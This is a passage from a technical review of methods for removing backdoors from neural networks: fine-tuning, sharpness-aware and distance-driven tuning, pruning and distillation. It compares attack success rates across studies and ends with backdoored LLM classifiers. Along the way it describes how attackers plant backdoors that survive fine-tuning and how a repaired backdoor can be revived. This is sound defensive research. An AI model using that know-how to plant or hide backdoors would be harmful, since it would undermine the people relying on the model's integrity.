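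On CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data, ordinary fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks from 95.7% to 38.8%, and FT-SAM cut it to 2.5%. Clean accuracy was about 92% with both methods. FT-SAM improved most on the attacks that had resisted ordinary fine-tuning, such as LF, where the ASR was 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.8% after FT-SAM. With only 1% clean data, FT-SAM still left no attack with an ASR above 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR was 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% after FT-SAM, but FT-SAM's clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

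The poison rate was 10% for all those networks, except in some further tests at 5%. Min and colleagues ran a simplified version of FT-SAM on their 19 lightly poisoned cases. The average ASR afterwards was 22.1%, compared with 0.5% after feature shift tuning.

### Moving away from the backdoored weights

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, found that ordinary fine-tuning often moves in a useful direction but stops too soon. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on all the clean data and drew a straight line from the starting weights through the fine-tuned ones:

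w(t) = w_start + t(w_tuned − w_start)

At t = 1, where fine-tuning ends, most of the backdoors examined were still strong. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the attack success rate (ASR) fell substantially, while the loss on clean data hardly changed.

They explain this with a second-order approximation. Poisoned training left the weights near a minimum of the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. At a minimum the slope is zero, so only the curvature matters at first:

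L_backdoor(t) − L_backdoor(0) ≈ (t²/2) ΔᵀHΔ

Here Δ is the total change made by fine-tuning, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Doubling the distance along the same line roughly quadruples the increase in backdoor loss. Moving the weights far does not necessarily erase a backdoor, though, because the curvature may be close to zero in the direction they move.

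The method that follows from this, D3, pushes the last layer as far as possible from its backdoored weights while keeping the clean loss acceptable. It minimises

−‖w − w₀‖ + λ max(0, L − c)

and constrains the length of w. Wei and colleagues set λ to 10 and c to 0.1, so the clean loss counts only when it exceeds 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label.

D3 is similar to feature shift tuning. If w and w₀ have the same length, then ‖w − w₀‖² = 2‖w₀‖² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩, so increasing the distance between them is equivalent to reducing their inner product. The methods differ in that feature shift tuning begins with a random last layer, and D3 lets the clean loss rise to a set limit.

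The next table gives Wei and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 10% and 5% clean data.

| Attack | ASR before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| LF | 99.3% | 78.4% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Input-aware | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.06% |

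D3's clean accuracy was within one point of FT-SAM's on all five.

An attacker who expects fine-tuning can use sharpness-aware minimisation to plant the backdoor in a flat region, where changing the weights has little effect on the backdoor loss. Wei and colleagues tried this at three strengths. For BadNets, the attack success rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 26%, 33% and 71% as the strength increased. At the highest strength, it was 55% after FT-SAM and 1.2% after D3. Because the trigger was the same throughout, this is good evidence that curvature affects how well fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

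Curvature does not explain every difference between attacks. *BackdoorBench* measured curvature on triggered images and found that BadNets, which is easy to erase, lies in a sharp region and LF in a flat one. But SSBA can also lie in a sharp region, and ordinary fine-tuning left its ASR at 74.8% in Wei and colleagues' tests.

### Audits from 2026

Two recent studies re-ran these methods under common conditions. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) repeated the whole process, from poisoning to repair, with BackdoorBench's standard settings. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the BadNets ASR to 5% or below in all 11 runs. Against Blended, LF and two other attacks, ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that add pruning or distillation to it reached that level in only 1 of 69 runs combined. The 5% limit is fair because comparable networks with almost no poisoned training images had ASRs between 0.6% and 4.5%.

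Their result is compatible with Sha and colleagues' success because the setups differ. BackdoorBench's defender has 5% of the training data and a moderate learning rate, whereas Sha and colleagues' had the whole training set and a peak learning rate of 0.1. Sha and colleagues tested only a poison rate of 10%, so their results do not show whether their learning-rate schedule works at lower poison rates.

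Xu and colleagues also found that the attacker's training schedule affects the repair. BackdoorBench gradually lowers the learning rate for most of its backdoored networks. For WaNet, Input-aware and one other attack, the rate never drops, because the first drop is set for epoch 100, when training ends. When Xu and colleagues trained BadNets networks at that constant rate, the three fine-tuning methods reached 5% in 15 of 33 cases, compared with all 33 under the usual schedule. The constant-rate networks were harder to repair even though they fit clean data less well and fine-tuning improves their accuracy by about two points, so a poor fit does not always make a backdoor easier to erase.

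Such details may explain why published figures for the same attack disagree. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.8% in Zhu and colleagues' comparison and 38.9% in Wei and colleagues'. But for the Input-aware attack, the ASR was 65.9% in the first study and 1.7% in the second. The Input-aware networks had clean accuracies of 94.0% and 90.7% before fine-tuning, so they were probably trained differently.

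The other study, *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), gave every method the same 5% of clean data on three image datasets and looked for settings that brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 10% or below. Ordinary fine-tuning reached that threshold on all three datasets for the BadNets attack, in only some runs on two of them for WaNet, and never for Input-aware. D3 reached it for every attack on every dataset, with an ASR of at most 0.05% for Input-aware.

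Removing a backdoor with D3 can greatly reduce accuracy on one class even when overall accuracy rises. On CIFAR-100, after D3 removed the Input-aware backdoor, clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher than before, but accuracy on the worst-affected class had fallen by 25 points, or about 25 of its 100 test photographs. Some drop in the worst of 100 classes would be expected by chance, but probably not one that large. For BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-100, D3 lowered overall accuracy by more than seven points. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 0.6 points for BadNets and raised it by two for WaNet.

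## Pruning inactive neurons before fine-tuning

Fine-pruning deletes part of a backdoored network and then fine-tunes the rest. Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2018, after Gu and colleagues noticed that triggered inputs activate some neurons that clean inputs don't. If those neurons carry the backdoor, a defender can find them without knowing the trigger by looking for neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs.

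A neuron in these networks multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is dormant if its output is zero or near zero on clean inputs.

### The procedure

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture, and a "neuron" here means everything that one filter outputs. Later layers encode features more sparsely than earlier ones, so deleting neurons there has a larger effect. The steps are:

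1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which was 4% in their tests of pruning.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning has roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that are inactive on all inputs, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate (ASR). The defender next removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the ASR drops while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender starts removing neurons that the normal task needs, and stops when clean accuracy drops.

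In the three networks tested, the attack success rate collapsed after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so she can't measure this rate and has to keep pruning until accuracy on clean data drops.

### Why silent neurons survive fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone can fail because it never reaches the dormant neurons. Write a neuron's output as

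h = max(0, u·a + b)

where a stands for the outputs of the previous layer, u for the neuron's incoming weights and b for its bias. The neuron contributes v × h to a sum s in the next layer, where v is its outgoing weight. If u·a + b is negative for some clean input, then h is zero, and a slight change in u or b leaves it at zero. The gradients for that input are

∂L/∂v = h × ∂L/∂s = 0 and ∂L/∂u = 0

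A single clean input that activates the neuron is enough to produce a gradient. But if the neuron is inactive on the whole clean set, its weights stay as the attacker set them, apart from slight shrinkage from weight decay.

A network whose backdoor is in such neurons behaves almost as the Bayesian argument predicts. The loss on clean data does not depend on these neurons' weights, so clean data cannot change them, just as clean photographs could not change the odds between hypotheses B and C. Pruning avoids this problem by deleting the neurons that clean data leave inactive. In Bayesian terms, it acts like a strong prior against networks with inactive neurons, applied after training.

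The argument applies only to the dormant neuron's own weights. Clean inputs activate the earlier layers, so fine-tuning changes those layers, which may change the signal the neuron receives when an image contains the trigger. Fine-tuning could therefore still disable a backdoor in dormant neurons.

### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three backdoors from earlier work. The first made a face recogniser trained on 1,283 people identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second made a spoken-digit recogniser report the next digit up when the audio contained a noise pattern, so "three" became "four". The third was in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector and was triggered by a Post-it note.

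| Task | ASR before | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

The traffic-sign attack aims for any wrong answer, so its ASR compares accuracy with and without the trigger. An ASR of 28.8% with a clean accuracy of 87.3% means the repaired detector correctly classified about 62% of the signs with Post-it notes, up from less than 1%. The baseline on this measure is nearly 9%, so fine-pruning weakened this backdoor but did not erase it.

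The digit and traffic-sign results fit the dormant-neuron account, because fine-tuning alone left much of the backdoor in place and pruning alone removed more of it. The face result fits poorly, because fine-tuning alone brought the ASR to zero even though the backdoor neurons were clearly visible in the recordings of average activity. Changes in the earlier layers may have been enough to break that backdoor.

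### Backdoors that share neurons with the normal task

Liu and colleagues also trained networks in which the backdoor used the same neurons as the normal task, and pruning could not remove it without a large loss of clean accuracy. In face recognition, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR dropped. In spoken-digit recognition, lowering the ASR to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original backdoor.

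Fine-tuning should work better on a shared backdoor, because clean inputs activate its neurons and so give them a gradient. It did on traffic signs, where fine-tuning alone cut the shared backdoor's ASR from 89.9% to 41.9% but barely reduced the original backdoor's. On spoken digits, however, it cut the ASR only from 78% to 52%, a smaller fall than for the original backdoor, and on faces it cut the ASR to zero for both backdoors.

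Fine-pruning reduced the success rate of the spoken-digit backdoor that shared neurons with the normal task to 0%. Removing only idle neurons should not have affected this backdoor. Pruning probably also removed some of the shared neurons before accuracy fell far enough to stop it, and fine-tuning then restored the normal task without the backdoor.

When a backdoor overlaps with the clean task, clean training can therefore change the weights the backdoor depends on. This may erase the backdoor, but clean training may also preserve it if the normal task needs the same features.

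Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measured the overlap between the clean and backdoor tasks as the angle between the loss gradients on a batch of clean images and a batch of triggered ones. An angle near 90° means that training on one task hardly affects the other, and they count about 70° as close enough. For BadNets the angle was 79°, and fine-pruning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.5%. For the Composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, the angle was 43°, and the attack success rate was still 91.3% after fine-pruning.

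They also varied the overlap while keeping the trigger the same. When a patch worked on pictures of every class, the angle was 79° and fine-pruning left an ASR of 1.0%. When it worked on only one class, the network had to recognise that class as well as the patch. The angle then fell to about 50°, and fine-pruning left an ASR of 7% to 50%, depending on the classes. More overlap made the backdoor harder to remove in this experiment, even though fine-pruning includes fine-tuning.

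However, the angle is only a rough guide. At an angle of 73°, fine-pruning left 60% of the Lira attack, which hides its trigger in faint noise, while at 62° it left less than 1% of a backdoor triggered by an Instagram filter.

Min and colleagues also attributed the failure of ordinary fine-tuning at low poison rates to overlap. Zhang and colleagues had more success with fine-pruning at a poison rate of 1%, which left an ASR of 1.3% for a patch and 5.9% for Blended. But their repairs lowered clean accuracy by between four and five points, compared with about two for Min and colleagues' fine-tuning.

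### Finding backdoor neurons by disturbing them

Later pruning methods target neurons that respond strongly when the defender disturbs the network. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1, chosen to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. Backdoored networks lost accuracy more easily than clean ones and tended to predict the attacker's target label, even though no image contained the trigger.

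Wu and Wang explain this with the dormant-neuron account. A backdoor neuron outputs almost nothing on clean images, but a suitable change to its weights and bias can switch it on, and the network then behaves as if it had seen the trigger. Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It searches for masks that minimise

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

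where ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same number, and δ and ξ are the disturbances to weights and biases. The maximum is over disturbances of at most 0.4 in either direction. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance. With α at 0.2, the second term counts four times as much. The method finally deletes every neuron whose mask has fallen below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning.

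The search needs little data because it adjusts few numbers. The classifier had about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. Wu and Wang gave each method 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over six attacks.

| Method | Average ASR | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
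| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Fine-pruning left a higher ASR than fine-tuning alone at either learning rate, though it preserved more accuracy. It may be less effective against backdoors partly because it prunes only one layer. Wu and Wang cut the ASR of a small handwritten-digit network to 0.4% by deleting two neurons in the second layer, and clean accuracy was 99%. Deleting 150 neurons in a later layer left an ASR of 4.4% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.5%.

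Without the disturbances, no mask came close to zero during the search. Deleting more than 5% of neurons, ranked by their masks, still lowered the ASR, but it also lowered clean accuracy because the ranking mixed backdoor neurons with useful ones.

### Backdoor neurons that are not silent

In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues train a copy of the network to increase its loss on clean images until its accuracy falls to about 10%, and record how much each neuron's weights change. The neurons whose weights change most also tend to change most when the copy unlearns triggered images instead. A defender can therefore rank neurons by their importance to the backdoor using only clean data.

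To check the ranking, Lin and colleagues measured how much the real trigger changed each neuron's output. Weight change under clean unlearning identified the most affected neurons better than any rival measure, including low average activity, which fine-pruning uses. The high-ranked neurons also tended to be more active on both clean and triggered images. This is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that sits mainly in dormant neurons, at least in the networks they examined.

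One repair method zeroes some of the backdoored network's weights before fine-tuning it. In the 15% of neurons that changed most, it zeroes the 70% of weights that changed most, so neurons that also serve the normal task keep some of their weights. On CIFAR-10, with 5% clean data, the average attack success rate over eight attacks was 2.2%, compared with 34.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, 36.5% for adversarial neuron pruning and 54.7% for fine-pruning. The method worked less well at a poison rate of 1%, possibly because the backdoor neurons changed less distinctly.

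Fine-tuning after the zeroing restored clean accuracy but also brought back a little of the backdoor. In a test on the Blended attack, zeroing cut the ASR to 0% and left clean accuracy at 82.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised accuracy to 91.4% and the ASR to 6.4%. For SSBA, the ASR rose from 0% to 7.6%. Lin and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large gradients, which held the ASR to 2.6% for Blended and 1.7% for SSBA. Clean fine-tuning can thus strengthen a backdoor when it starts from a damaged network, perhaps because the easiest way to recover accuracy also restores part of the backdoor.

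### Uneven results and hidden costs

Fine-pruning's results vary widely between studies. On CIFAR-10, it left the Blended attack with an ASR of 5.9% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 65.4% in Wu and Wang's and 99.3% in Lin and colleagues'. For BadNets, Lin and colleagues report an ASR of 57.1%, while Xu and colleagues got it to 5% or below in all 11 of their runs, even though both groups used BackdoorBench. Fine-pruning can also work on difficult triggers. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it cut WaNet's ASR to 1.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 17.1%.

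Xu and colleagues also measured what pruning does to networks that never had a backdoor. Fine-pruning lowered their clean accuracy by about one point under BackdoorBench's usual settings. The loss was 3.8 points when the clean data was 1% of the training set and 0.3 points when it was the whole set.

The accuracy lost to adversarial neuron pruning depended on how the defender chose the cut-off for deleting neurons. BackdoorBench chooses it by checking the attack success rate (ASR) on test images, which requires the trigger. Pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points with that cut-off, and by 6.4 points with one chosen by a rule that a real defender could apply.

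Lin and colleagues' repair did not appear to harm clean accuracy, which rose on average from 91.3% to 91.7%. Xu and colleagues traced the gain to the benchmark's use of a constant learning rate, which had left its networks not fully trained. When they applied the repair to networks that had never had a backdoor, accuracy rose by 1.1 points after training at a constant rate but fell by 2.6 points after training with a falling rate.

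### Newer pruning methods and other architectures

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) argues that pruning often selects the wrong weights to remove. Its method learns a pruning mask that is meant to remove the backdoor, and whose inverse is meant to preserve it. The method uses the inverse mask to help construct likely triggers from clean images, then uses those triggers to help refine the original mask. The paper reports results that are better than those of earlier pruning methods and competitive with those of the best fine-tuning methods.

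*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The attacks leave every training label correct. Deleting the least active neurons hardly reduced the ASR, because the network had learned the trigger in neurons it also used for clean inputs. The experiment tested pruning without the fine-tuning that normally follows.

In language models, a defender can prune attention heads, the components that determine which other words a model draws on when it processes a word. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways to choose the least informative heads to remove. A gradient-based method worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but other methods did better when the trigger was a writing style.

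In vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, the backdoor may be spread across many neurons. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that the trigger corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular combination of many neurons' outputs. Altering that direction in the activations or the weights changed the backdoor behaviour across several datasets and attacks. Pruning the least active neurons could easily miss such a backdoor, since each neuron involved may also respond to clean images. Karayalçin and colleagues found the direction by using the trigger, which a defender normally does not have.

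## Distillation from a fine-tuned or clean teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to transfer the abilities of a large network to a small one, but a defender can also use it to repair a backdoored network. The backdoored network is the student. It trains on clean images with correct labels, as in clean fine-tuning, and an extra term in the loss trains it to imitate a teacher whose backdoor is weaker or absent.

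Finding a teacher is difficult. A defender who already had a clean, accurate network for the task could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one. Li and colleagues therefore made the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored network.

### Neural attention distillation

The method has four steps:

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on clean data for ten epochs. The copy becomes the teacher, and its weights no longer change.
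2. Take the original backdoored network as the student.
3. Show both networks the same clean images and compute an "attention map" for each at several depths.
4. Train the student to classify the images correctly and to match the teacher's maps.

These maps are unrelated to the attention heads of language models. A convolutional layer outputs C channels, each a grid of numbers from one filter. The attention map adds up the squares of those numbers across the channels. At height h and width w,

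A(F)[h, w] = F₁[h, w]² + F₂[h, w]² + … + F_C[h, w]²

where F is the layer's whole output and F₁ to F_C are its channels. If two channels output 3 and 0 at some position, the map has the value 9 there, and if both output 1, it has the value 2. Strong responses therefore dominate, and the map does not record which channel they came from. On a stamped picture, the backdoored network's maps were concentrated on the trigger.

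The student minimises the average over clean images x, with labels y, of

L_CE(F_S(x), y) + β Σₗ ‖ A(F_Tˡ)/‖A(F_Tˡ)‖ − A(F_Sˡ)/‖A(F_Sˡ)‖ ‖

Here F_S(x) is the student's prediction, and L_CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct label. F_Tˡ and F_Sˡ are the outputs of the teacher and the student at depth l on the image x, and the sum runs over three depths. The bars ‖·‖ denote the length of a map treated as one long vector. Dividing a map by its length removes its overall strength and leaves only its pattern.

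The coefficient β sets the weight of the maps relative to the labels. Li and colleagues chose it separately for each attack. A real defender could not choose it by measuring the ASR, so they suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level. In one set of tests they used values as large as 10,000 or 20,000, but 50,000 ruined the network.

### Results on six attacks

The comparison used WideResNet-16-1, the small classifier from the running example, and gave every method 5% of the clean training data. Among the attacks tested, SIG adds faint wave-like stripes to the whole picture, and Refool adds what looks like a reflection in a window. The Refool test used traffic signs, and the other tests used CIFAR-10. One rival method, mode connectivity repair, uses clean data to train a path of weights between two copies of the backdoored network, then keeps a network from partway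 along that path.

| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | Attention distillation | Clean accuracy before and after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 85.7%, 81.2% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 19.6% | 81.2%, 79.2% |
| Blended | 99.97% | 36.6% | 93.6% | 64.3% | 4.0% | 85.0%, 81.7% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% | 75.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 9.2% | 82.4%, 80.3% |
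| SIG | 99.9% | 9.2% | 74.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 84.4%, 82.0% |
| Refool | 95.2% | 14.4% | 63.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 82.4%, 80.7% |
| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 25.59% | 7.22% | 83.5%, 80.8% |

Distillation had the lowest ASR on four attacks and came within a point of mode connectivity repair on the other two. All four methods reduced accuracy by similar amounts, between 2.7 and 3.7 points on average. Distillation only weakened the Trojan backdoor, which still worked on about one image in five. Fine-pruning did worse than fine-tuning alone on four of the six attacks. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the last convolutional layer of this small network has too few neurons to keep the backdoor separate from the normal task.

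Distillation also needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With 1% of the training set, it left an average ASR of 35.9% and lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. With 20%, the average ASR was close to zero, about ten points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why a partly cleaned teacher helps

Oddly, the student ends up cleaner than its teacher. Fine-tuning alone left the Trojan backdoor with an ASR of about 72%, so the teacher in that test was presumably still badly backdoored, yet its student's ASR was 20%. The student trains only on clean images, so its training never includes the teacher's responses to a trigger.

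Li and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthens the neurons that do the normal work. The attention map combines these small changes across channels, and the student picks up their total effect. They tested this by varying who taught whom:

- An untouched backdoored teacher did little good. A fine-tuned student that learned from it had only a slightly lower ASR.
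- A teacher trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data worked well. It cut the average ASR by more than 80%, and did better against the Trojan attack than the fine-tuned teacher. But it cost more accuracy.
- A fine-tuned teacher also worked with a fine-tuned student, and the ASR fell drastically.

The teacher therefore matters, but it doesn't have to be accurate. In one BadNets test, a teacher trained from scratch classified 61% of images correctly. Its student classified 75% correctly and had an attack success rate of 4.6%.

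The success of the fine-tuned pair is harder to explain. If teacher and student started as the same network, as the description suggests, their maps were almost identical at first, and the student had almost nothing to learn from them. The extra fine-tuning doesn't explain it either, because repeated fine-tuning brought no further improvement.

Part of the benefit may come from disturbing the network. Unlike the ordinary loss, the map term can still produce a large gradient when the network already fits the clean data, because β multiplies it by thousands. In the run described earlier, clean accuracy collapsed after one epoch of distillation but recovered to about 82% by the fifth, when the ASR was 4.2%. This looks similar to the effect of the large learning rates that erased backdoors in other experiments, though Li and colleagues do not propose this explanation.

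Training the student for longer did not help. After 20 epochs, it had begun to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping after about five. Further rounds of distillation sometimes raised the ASR by about two points. Stopping early may leave the student cleaner than its teacher partly because the student does not yet fully match the teacher.

What the student copied also made a large difference. The ASR of the BadNets backdoor stayed at 98.4% when the student matched the teacher's raw outputs channel by channel, but fell to 3.8% when it matched attention maps. Li and colleagues argue that backdoor neurons hardly respond to clean images, so matching them one at a time has little effect, whereas an attention map, which combines the channels, can pass a gradient even to inactive neurons. This could be true of a weakly active neuron, but not of one whose output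 is exactly zero, because the derivative of a square at zero is zero.

Matching raw outputs also did much worse than fine-tuning with no teacher, which left 17.2%. It may have kept the student from changing much, because a fine-tuned copy responds to clean images much as the original does, and the student had to reproduce every channel. The attention map fixes only the total across channels at each position, so the individual channels can still change.

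### Augmented images that resemble triggers

Li and colleagues were surprised by how well ordinary fine-tuning worked, and guessed that the reason was data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image so that the network sees more variety. They padded each image with a black border four pixels wide, cropped it back to its original size at a random position, sometimes flipped it, and blanked out a square (Cutout). The black edges might look enough like a black-and-white checkerboard to act as a trigger.

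If that is right, the "clean" data contained trigger-like images with correct labels, which breaks one assumption behind the Bayesian prediction. If all crop positions are equally likely, the three-by-three corner where the trigger sits is completely black in about 40% of the crops. But the trigger is a checkerboard, so the effect of these crops depends on how strongly the network also responds to a solid black corner.

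To test the idea, they repaired the same networks with one augmentation method at a time. Cutout blanked out a three-by-three square, and Mixup blended pairs of training images.

| Attack | ASR with Mixup | ASR with Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 68.2% | 28.2% |
| Trojan | 96.2% | 50.2% |
| Blended | 99.1% | 15.3% |
| Label-consistent | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| SIG | 52.1% | 99.95% |
| Refool | 8.8% | 91.9% |

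Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps only when the altered images resemble the trigger. Several of their results fit this conclusion. Mixup lays one picture over another, which resembles Refool's reflection trigger, and it nearly erased that backdoor. Cutout makes small squares and worked better than Mixup on the three patch triggers. The Blended result does not fit. Its trigger is a faint overlay, but Mixup left the backdoor intact while Cutout removed most of it. The comparison also lacks a run with no augmentation, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning alone would achieve.

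With the checkerboard at the centre of the picture, where black borders never reach, the ASR was 90.8% after fine-tuning and 5.8% after distillation. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 17.2% for the corner trigger. This difference fits the border explanation, but fine-tuning reduced the ASR of fainter central triggers to between 7.5% and 12.7%, which that explanation does not predict.

The attacker's use of augmentation matters too. In *MEDIC*, Xu, Tao and colleagues planted label-consistent backdoors with and without it. Existing repair methods could hardly remove the backdoor planted with augmentation, even though the defender used the same augmentation. This would follow from the conjecture, because a network that has already seen black borders with correct labels has learned to tell them apart from the trigger. But augmentation might also make the backdoor harder to remove by showing the network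 the trigger in many slightly different forms.

### Attention distillation in later comparisons

Later papers proposing rival methods reran attention distillation on their own backdoored networks. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the same network design as Li and colleagues. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a larger network and added datasets with more classes. The table gives the average ASR in each comparison.

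| Comparison | Before | Fine-tuning | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, six attacks | 99.0% | 37.4% | 7.2% |
| Xia and colleagues, six attacks | 87.5% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| *MEDIC*, nine attacks | 89.2% | 48.4% | 37.0% |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, nine backdoors | 87.3% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFAR-100, two trigger sizes | 99.9% | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Yan and colleagues, Mini-ImageNet, two trigger sizes | 98.9% | 15.0% | 44.0% |

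Distillation had almost no advantage over fine-tuning in the comparison by Xia and colleagues. They gave fine-tuning ten extra epochs, and they poisoned 20% of the training data for five of the six attacks, which may have made the backdoors easier to remove. The backdoors in *MEDIC* were harder to remove, and its label-consistent backdoor still had an ASR of 95.9% after distillation. On Mini-ImageNet, distillation did worse than fine-tuning.

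Distillation also reduced accuracy more on better networks. Yan and colleagues started with CIFAR-10 classifiers that were about 95% accurate and found that distillation lowered accuracy by more than four points. They attribute the smaller loss in the original paper to its weak starting networks.

They also tested whether adding copies of the trigger could revive an apparently erased backdoor. After distillation, a single three-by-three patch had an ASR of 7.1%. Four copies raised it to 84.3% and nine copies to 100%. On a network repaired with DHBE, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, nine copies had an ASR of only 1%, so the increase is not simply due to the patches covering the image.

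### Graphs, clones and invented images

Xia and colleagues extended attention distillation by making the student copy relations between layers. They treat each layer's attention map as a node in a graph and the distance between two maps as an edge. The student is trained to match the teacher's nodes and edges, and a third loss term compares each student map with the teacher's maps at every depth. Matching only the nodes, which is equivalent to the original method, left an average ASR of 5.7%. Adding the edges lowered it to 3.0%, and adding the third term lowered it to 2.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.4%.

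*MEDIC* discards the backdoored weights altogether. The student has the same design as the backdoored network but starts from scratch, and learns to reproduce that network's internal activations on clean images. To avoid copying the backdoor, it copies only the neurons that matter for each image, by adding to the classification loss the term

Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × [(fᵢ*(x) − fᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

where fᵢ* and fᵢ are the outputs of neuron i in the old and new networks, and σᵢ is how much the old neuron's output usually varies. The weight wᵢ(x) is large only if the neuron responds unusually strongly to image x and its output has a large effect on the classification. A neuron that serves both the backdoor and the normal task can therefore pass on its normal role without the other.

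Across the nine attacks, the average ASR fell to about 8%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The method helped most with backdoors that were hard to remove. It cut the label-consistent ASR to 16.8%, while the five rival methods left it between 70% and 100%. On BadNets, it was no better than fine-tuning. When the student copied all neurons equally, the average ASR was still 36%, so a network trained from scratch on only clean images could acquire a backdoor from its teacher's activations.

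DHBE, the method of Yan and colleagues, needs no real images. The student begins as a copy of the backdoored teacher, and two other networks compete with it. One invents images on which student and teacher disagree, and the student learns to agree with the teacher on them. The other invents small patches that change the student's output as much as possible, and the student learns to ignore them. The student minimises

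E‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁ + λ E‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁

where T and S are the outputs of teacher and student, x is an invented image, p is an invented patch, E is an average, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. With λ at 0.1, the average ASR over nine CIFAR-10 backdoors fell from 87.3% to 1.6%, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

This success does not bear directly on the Bayesian puzzle, because the invented patches provide examples, missing from clean data, of small patches that should not change the answer. But even with λ set to zero, when the student received no penalty for reacting to patches, the ASR dropped from 100% to 8.9%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to layers that rescale activations using running averages. The patched images still passed through the student and shifted those averages, which weakened its response to the trigger.

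### Small clean teachers for language models

A clean teacher may be easier to find for a language model, because the defender can download a small model from its original publisher. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all of BERT's weights on the clean task data, then used it as the teacher to repair much larger backdoored text classifiers built on Llama 3, Vicuna or Qwen2.5. To save memory, they trained the larger models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them.

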